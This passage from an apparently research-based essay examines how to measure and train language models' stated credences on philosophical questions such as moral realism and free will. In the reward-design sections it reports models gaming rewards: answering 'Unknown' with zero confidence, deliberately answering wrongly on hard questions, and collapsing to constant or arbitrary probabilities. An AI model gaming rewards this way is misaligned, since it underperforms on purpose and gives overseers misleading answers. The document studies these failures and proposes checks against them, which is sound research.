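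These were ratings of arguments, not credences in philosophical claims. Cooper and colleagues' ACCoRD test comes closer to measuring credences. It has nearly 14,000 consistency rules of 18 types, and the team checked and approved 567 of these rules. One type compares a model's P(A) with the P(A and B) stated by a separate instance of the same model. In August 2026, the best models were still well below perfect consistency on the approved rules. Some of the rules concern preferences instead of probabilities, so the overall score doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from incoherent credences. Still, the near-perfect results on simple sums do not extend to every logical relation between conceptual questions.

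### Beliefs that survive new information

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence changes when it is given good evidence. Research on *belief stability* examines whether a belief persists when it should. This research draws on Leitgeb's idea that a belief should remain probable when one supposes anything else one has not ruled out.

Two models could each have a credence of 65 percent in free will but divide it differently between compatibilism and libertarianism. One might give compatibilism 50 percent, libertarianism 15 and no free will 35, while the other gives them 10, 55 and 35. If compatibilism is ruled out, the first model's credence in free will should fall to 0.15/0.50, or 30 percent, and the second's to 0.55/0.90, or about 61 percent. The first model's credence in free will therefore depends much more on compatibilism than the second's does.

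The experiments so far use factual statements. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) had 21 open models judge true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, then put 100 other statements before each question. Some of these were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

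After reading statements with invented names, the typical model stopped calling true about half of the true city statements it had accepted before. After statements from fiction, the share was 17 to 27 percent. None of the added statements contradicted the facts about real cities, so by Leitgeb's standard these beliefs were fragile. But a change to "neither true nor false" also counted as a retraction, and a model that has just read 100 made-up facts might reasonably take the next sentence to be made up too. The retractions clustered around ambiguous, technical or obscure statements.

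Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a score from 0 to 1. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of 12 open models to sort statements into those the model treats as true, false or neither. For a statement *P* that the model treats as true, the score is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

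where *x* ranges over all the other statements in the same subject that the model does not treat as false. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" that the classifier gives to any statement it counts as a belief. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the researchers had each model process a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and applied a classifier to the resulting activity. If a belief stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 such statements, its score is 0.88.

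That was the typical average for beliefs about city locations, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. A statement's probability alone predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile across models, which suggests that the score reflects more than noise, although all the models were tested on the same statements with the same method.

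Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero in the expected direction in just 11 combinations. The score seems to capture a real tendency, but it only weakly predicts how any one model will respond when challenged.

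This method would be difficult to apply to philosophy because the classifiers learn from statements whose truth is known. A researcher could use stated probabilities instead, asking for a model's credence in free will under each of 20 suppositions that the model does not reject. A low score would not necessarily be a fault, since a sharp fall in credence on the supposition that compatibilism is false may correctly reflect how much the answer depends on compatibilism. A credence that never changed under any supposition could also be a fault, if the model was failing to take relevant suppositions into account.

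## Whether the numbers are stable enough to reward

A developer could try to train a model to state a better credence in free will. That requires a score that separates better credences from worse ones, and stated numbers that mean roughly the same thing each time. Researchers have had considerable success with factual questions, but both requirements are hard to meet for philosophical claims.

### How a reward changes a stated probability

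In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the average for that question and less likely if it scores below.

The usual score for a probability is the *Brier score*, named after Glenn Brier, who published it for weather forecasts in 1950. If the model states a probability *c*, and *z* is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, then

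$$\text{loss} = (c - z)^2$$

Lower losses are better, so the reward is the negative of the loss. Suppose a claim is true and the model states 90, 80, 60 and 40 percent in four runs. The losses are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, averaging about 0.14. The update makes 80 and 90 more likely, makes 40 much less likely and hardly affects 60. If the claim is false, the update makes 40 and 60 more likely instead. Over many similar claims of which 70 percent are true, these updates cancel out when the model states 70 percent. This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real credence.

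A model can learn only from the numbers it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that training pushes a model towards a number in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model writes "30%" in one reply out of a hundred, the push towards 30 is a hundredth of the difference between that number's expected reward and the average reward. Before training, three open models stated confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their replies to mathematics questions, even though many of their answers were wrong. A model that writes "65%" for moral realism in nearly every run would similarly learn almost nothing from the reward, because it rarely states any other number.

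### Training confidence on questions with answers

The best-known method comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states how likely the answer is to be right. Its reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is now 1 if the answer is right. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards an accurate probability. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states exactly *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of success.

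Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The calibration error was 37 points after ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, and 3 points after training with their method. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0 and 62.1 percent). In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error was 26 points after ordinary training and 10 points after theirs.

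The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike the training questions, the model's calibration error averaged 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before either kind of training. But the model still tended to give incompatible answers probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. A developer who trained a model on facts and then trusted its credences about metaethics would be assuming that the improvement carries over to a much more distant subject.

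The reward needs a term for correct answers. Without it, the expected reward for an honest probability *p* is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a model can earn a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. On easy mathematics problems, a small Qwen model was right 95 percent of the time when they rewarded only correct answers, and 0.03 percent when they rewarded only the Brier score.

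A reward can also make the model stop trying on questions it will probably get wrong. When Tan and colleagues gave the Brier term double weight, the expected reward became 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below one half. The model then scores better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. On one set of reading questions, accuracy fell from 21 to 10 percent on the hardest questions but only from 63 to 53 percent on the easiest. Equal weights caused no such loss. The same problem would arise in philosophy if a developer let the model choose which claim to make, since it could get a perfect Brier score by giving 100 percent to "Some people believe in free will".

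Later methods mostly change how the model explores or what it reports. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Wang and colleagues add a preparatory step that teaches the model to use the whole scale. They have it answer each training question 50 times and give each reply a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's result (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then train on equal numbers of replies for each target. On general questions outside the mathematical training material, the extra step reduced the calibration errors of five existing methods from 24–48 points to 17–19. Nobody can calculate a success rate for moral realism, so this step can't be used there.

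### How noise makes a flat 50 percent pay

Suppose a claim is true with probability *q*, and the model's stated number *C* varies from run to run with mean *m* and variance *v*. Suppose also that the variation is independent of whether the claim is true. Expanding the square gives

$$E[(C-Z)^2] = E[C^2] - 2E[C]E[Z] + E[Z^2]$$

The average of *C*² is *m*² + *v*. Since *Z* is always 0 or 1, *Z*² equals *Z*, and its average is *q*. Substituting these and rearranging,

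$$E[(C-Z)^2] = q(1-q) + (m-q)^2 + v$$

The first term is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have. The second is the loss from being wrong on average, and the third is the loss from noise.

If *q* and *m* are both 0.6 and the standard deviation is 20 points, *v* is 0.04 and the model's expected loss is 0.24 + 0 + 0.04, or 0.28. A model that always writes "50%" has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.01 + 0, or 0.25. It therefore gets a higher reward than the first model, even though only the first model is right on average.

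The independence assumption is mild here. When a model answers one philosophical question repeatedly, the truth is the same in every run, so the variation between runs cannot correlate with it. In a related result, Wang and colleagues prove that if some share of a model's numbers differ from the true probability by at least *δ*, the expected loss exceeds *q*(1 − *q*) by at least *δ*² times that share.

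When *m* equals *q*, always answering 50 percent scores better on average than giving the noisy answer whenever the standard deviation is larger than the distance between *q* and 0.5. The standard deviation must exceed 40 points for a claim with a probability of 0.9, but only 10 points for one with a probability of 0.6. The earlier illustrative variances of 0.02 between wordings and 0.01 between runs give a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that much noise, always answering 50 percent would beat an unbiased answer on every claim with a probability between 33 and 67 percent, which probably includes many contested philosophical claims.

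Averaging 20 answers solves this problem for a researcher who only wants to measure a credence, but not in training if the reward scores each reply separately, as it normally does.

The best response is to state 60 percent every time, which lowers the loss to 0.24, and training on real outcomes pushes the model towards that answer. But the model would have to learn a separate number for each claim, whereas 50 percent is a tolerable answer to every contested claim. If the model can't remove the noise from its judgement, it does best to move each credence part of the way towards its average. For example, with the reliability of 0.57 calculated earlier for single answers and an average credence of 50 percent, it should report a first impression of 80 percent as about 67 percent.

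Some current models already score worse on factual questions than they would by hedging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that several had worse Brier scores than a "calibrated-random" baseline, presumably one that guesses and states its chance of guessing right. These models were reasonably accurate, but that did not make up for their poor probability estimates.

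### Targets from people and other models

A philosophical claim has no *z*, and the simplest replacement is a survey percentage. A developer could penalise the squared distance between a model's credence in moral realism and 0.62, the share of philosophers who accept or lean towards it. The model would learn to forecast the survey, which is a useful skill, but that share is not even the profession's average credence in moral realism. Shi and Haupt's training on philosophers' answers shows that a model can improve at a similar task while its answers become more uniform.

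A survey target would also penalise discovery. If a model found a powerful new argument for moral realism and raised its credence to 90 percent, its loss would rise from 0 to 0.08. A model could game the target most easily by memorising the published results. A developer could prevent that by commissioning new surveys and keeping them private, but the model could still earn a high reward by estimating how popular each view is without considering whether it is true.

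An expert judge could instead read the model's reasoning and reward good arguments, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes. The model would learn to write what the judge finds convincing, which could mean better arguments but could also mean confident prose, familiar citations and conclusions the judge already holds. Grading the reasoning also doesn't settle which credence the model should state, and if the judge decides which number the arguments support, the model is trained to match the judge's own credence. Using several judges who disagree about the conclusion would make it harder for the model to earn reward by flattering any one of them.

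Experts are expensive, so developers would be tempted to use a model as the judge. A model judges badly when it is much weaker than the model it assesses. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), model judges did worse than random guessing when assessing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

That paper proposes *peer prediction*, which scores answers by mutual predictability, roughly how much one model's answers help to predict another's. Used as a training reward, it restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when a model about one-sixtieth its size calculated the reward. A model that always answers 50 percent should score low, because its answers don't help to predict any other model's. But models that share a prejudice would score well. If they favour compatibilism because they have read the same texts,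 each one's answer helps to predict the others', whether or not compatibilism is true.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but better calibrated model to correct a stronger one. The method doesn't require the correct answers to the questions, and it cut calibration error by more than 40 percent on common multiple-choice tests. But it does require knowing that the weaker model is better calibrated, which researchers can establish for trivia but not for questions about God.

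### Rewarding coherence and agreement across wordings

Without choosing a target, a developer could reward a model for having credences that fit together. Andrews and Sarkar suggest penalizing a model during training by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a set of its answers. This profit can be calculated exactly without knowing the outcomes, so they could apply the measure to probabilities of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Those answers were three to four times as incoherent as the answers about the next day.

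The model would learn to give numbers that satisfy the rules it is tested on, and a model can easily satisfy many of those rules without holding any view. The table shows how a model that always writes "50%" would do.

| Check | What the constant gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism and its denial add up to 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 | Pass |
| Two wordings of moral realism get the same number | 50 and 50 | Pass |
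| "God exists and moral realism is true" is no likelier than "God exists" | 50 and 50 | Pass |
| Moral realism matches the weighted average of its probability if God exists and if God doesn't | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Compatibilism, libertarianism and no free will add up to 100 | 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 | Fail |
| "Moral realism and God" plus "moral realism and no God" equals moral realism | 50 + 50, compared with 50 | Fail |

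A constant answer fails only when the researcher splits a claim into mutually exclusive cases and asks about each one separately. Asking for the probability of moral realism given that God exists isn't enough, even though this also uses the law of total probability.

Splitting claims into cases doesn't rule out every empty answer. A model could assign the same credence to every listed case, and its credence in free will would then depend on how many versions of compatibilism the researcher listed. A model that is certain of one complete philosophical system also passes every coherence test.

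Agreement across wordings is a weak target on its own, because a model can satisfy it by stating the same credence for every question. But it does penalise a model whose credences change with the wording, which agreement between answers to an identical prompt does not. If a model always states 90 percent when a prompt mentions moral "truths" and 15 percent when it mentions moral "facts", a reward that compares only answers to the same prompt gives it a perfect score.

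A theorem in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* shows that this kind of dependence is a predictable result of ordinary pre-training. Suppose half of all authors assert moral realism and half deny it, but realists write 70 percent of the formal texts and anti-realists write 70 percent of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give moral realism a probability of 70 percent after a formal question and 30 percent after an informal one. Someone could use formal language to sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if moral realism is true for 70 cents, buy it back for 30 cents using informal language, and keep 40 cents whether or not moral realism is true. More data would not remove the gap, because pre-training never compares the model's answers in two contexts.

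This is reasonable as a prediction, since style is evidence about who wrote a text. It becomes a fault when the model is advising a user, because the user's writing style is not evidence about morality.

### Stability before training or through it

One response is that a reward needs a stable quantity to act on. If most of the variation in a model's credence comes from wording, a reward for "70%" may reinforce a reaction to the word "truths" without changing the model's view of moral realism. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) offer some support for this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The models they tested gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time. Common calibration methods left these violations unchanged, so a good average score on factual questions did not make the models' probabilities coherent. Dies and colleagues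 also found little exact coherence in models' internal representations, but they argue that approximate coherence is enough to make probability theory a useful standard.

The opposing view is that developers shouldn't wait for stability, because nothing in normal training rewards it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers score each answer separately, so training doesn't penalize contradictions between answers. They propose scoring groups of related answers together. More data might eventually make answers consistent too, but they point out that developers have already used most of the easily available text, and the inconsistencies remain.

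There is also a theoretical reason to expect such training to improve answers as well as make them consistent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that several training methods without answer keys have matched training on correct answers. It argues that they all push a model towards the set of answers that is jointly most probable across contexts, which is equivalent to preferring answers with a short overall description. If a model's judgements in different contexts are mostly right, making them agree should correct the wrong ones. It is plausible that they are mostly right for arithmetic and geography, but nobody knows whether they are for metaethics.

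Training studies show that stated probabilities can become steadier and more informative. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, first taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. They never told the model the biases of half the coins, and it could imitate flips of these coins but could not say how often they landed heads. They then rewarded the model for stating biases that predicted its own flips. On ten coins left out of this stage, the match between stated and produced biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other coins reached 0.62.

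The coin experiment works because the right stated probability is the model's own sampling frequency. In philosophy, a model's credence can legitimately differ from how often it gives an answer. If a model has 75 percent credence in atheism but answers "Yes" every time, rewarding it for matching its stated credence to that frequency would teach it to state 100 percent. Matching stated credences to bets or to decisions with specified stakes would be safer, since those depend on how confident the model is.

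In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to stabilise models' beliefs directly. They had two open models answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers still visible. The probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Since a model learns nothing about the world from its own answers, its probabilities should not shift in a predictable direction. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift and left accuracy about the same.

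Training the model to stabilise its beliefs did not reliably improve its calibration. When the trained Llama model saw five of its own sampled answers in the prompt, its calibration error was lower than the original model's on all three question sets. With one sampled answer, the error was lower on one set, higher on another and barely different on the third. Kim and colleagues write that their method stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness". The method compares answers within one conversation about one question, so it doesn't address dependence on wording, and they list reducing that dependence as an open problem.

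The most relevant experiments are in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, because they penalise disagreement between formats. The paper trained a small Qwen model on facts and penalised it when its probabilities for a claim and its denial did not add up to 100 percent, or when a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same claim produced different probabilities. For a typical claim and its denial, the sum was 66 points away from 100 after training without the penalty and less than 1 point away after training with it.

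But two of the four training runs with the penalty collapsed. The collapsed models' probabilities agreed with each other but no longer had any connection with the truth. The paper identifies two forms of collapse, one in which every credence is 50 percent and one in which credences are extreme and consistent but unrelated to the facts. The same penalty, data and starting model could therefore produce an informative model or an uninformative one, depending on chance in training.

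Adding a Brier score on claims with known answers largely solved this. Eight of ten runs then met the paper's standard for stability, and a ninth narrowly missed it. Average accuracy was slightly higher than without the penalty. The difference between the two question formats fell from about 23 points to 8. The Brier score alone did not reduce that difference, so training needed both terms, one for accuracy and one for consistency. A larger model was less stable under the same settings, although a few exploratory runs with adjusted settings all succeeded.

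These results favour the view that training can create stability, at least for factual claims. Pres, Li and colleagues likewise say that developers need a term tied to correct answers to prevent trivial solutions, and they cite evidence that consistency training can make a model more inclined to agree with its users. The experiments applied the Brier score to facts about the real world and not to claims about invented objects, for which 50 percent was the honest answer. Philosophical claims such as moral realism would also lack a Brier score, so developers could apply the term only to other subjects. No study has tested whether scoring a model on facts would keep its credence in moral realism informative.

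The greater risk is that training will teach the model an arbitrary number. The earlier model gave moral realism 90 percent under three wordings and 15 percent under two. If a penalty pulls all five answers together equally strongly, they will settle near their average of 60 percent, and a different mix of wordings would have a different average. The trained credence will then stay stable in every later test of rewording, even though it came from the developer's choice of prompts. Nobody will be able to tell from the finished model that its answers once differed.

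A defender of training could reply that people also start with conflicting opinions and settle them by reflection. That is a fair reply if the training makes the model reason about the conflict, for example by having it compare the five prompts, notice whether "truths" and "facts" differ in meaning, and explain which answer it would give up. Training that only penalizes the numbers doesn't require the model to do any of this.

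Training several copies of the model, each with a different random seed and sample of wordings, would help to show whether the training brings out an existing tendency or creates an arbitrary number. If the copies end with credences of 62, 66 and 68 percent in moral realism, something in the model or its training text is leading them to similar answers. If they end at 20, 55 and 85 percent, the number is a product of the training run. Close agreement could still reflect a shared bias, but wide disagreement would be a clear reason to stop the training.

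For now, developers have good reason to penalise contradictions, provided they also train on questions with known answers and check for collapse. Rewarding a particular credence in moral realism is much harder to justify.

### What to check before rewarding a credence

The limits below are suggested starting points, and a developer should fix them before seeing the results.

1. Write down the claim, its definitions and what the reward measures. If the target is a survey percentage, call the result a forecast of the survey. Allow a non-numerical answer, and go on only if at least 90 percent of runs give a number.
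2. Ask the question in at least ten wordings, with four runs of each. The standard deviation of single answers should be below 10 points, and the averages for any two wordings should be within 10 points of each other. If they aren't, check whether the wordings express different claims.
3. Compare the expected loss with that of a constant 50 percent, using the noise formula. If the constant would do as well, reduce the noise or reward the average of several answers.
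4. Add a premise that ought to matter. A model's credence in free will should fall by at least 30 points if a scientist remotely controls every human decision. An irrelevant premise of the same length should move it by less than 5.
5. Ask in separate conversations about the claim, its denial and at least three cases that exclude one another and cover every possibility. The claim and its denial should add up to between 95 and 105 percent, and the cases to between 90 and 110. Repeat the test with a different division into cases.
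6. Put a user's opinion, a role sentence and a long conversation about cooking before the question. None of them should move the credence by more than 5 points.
7. Check that the credence predicts something else the model does, such as its recommendations when the costs of each mistake are stated.
8. Run the whole training procedure on factual questions whose answers the reward never uses. It should improve the Brier score on them, including in subjects absent from training, and should beat a constant.
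9. Train at least five copies with different random seeds and different wordings, then test them on wordings that none of them has seen. Their credences should be within 10 points of one another, and each copy should pass the tests in items 4 and 5 again, since a model that has collapsed to a constant would agree with its copies perfectly.
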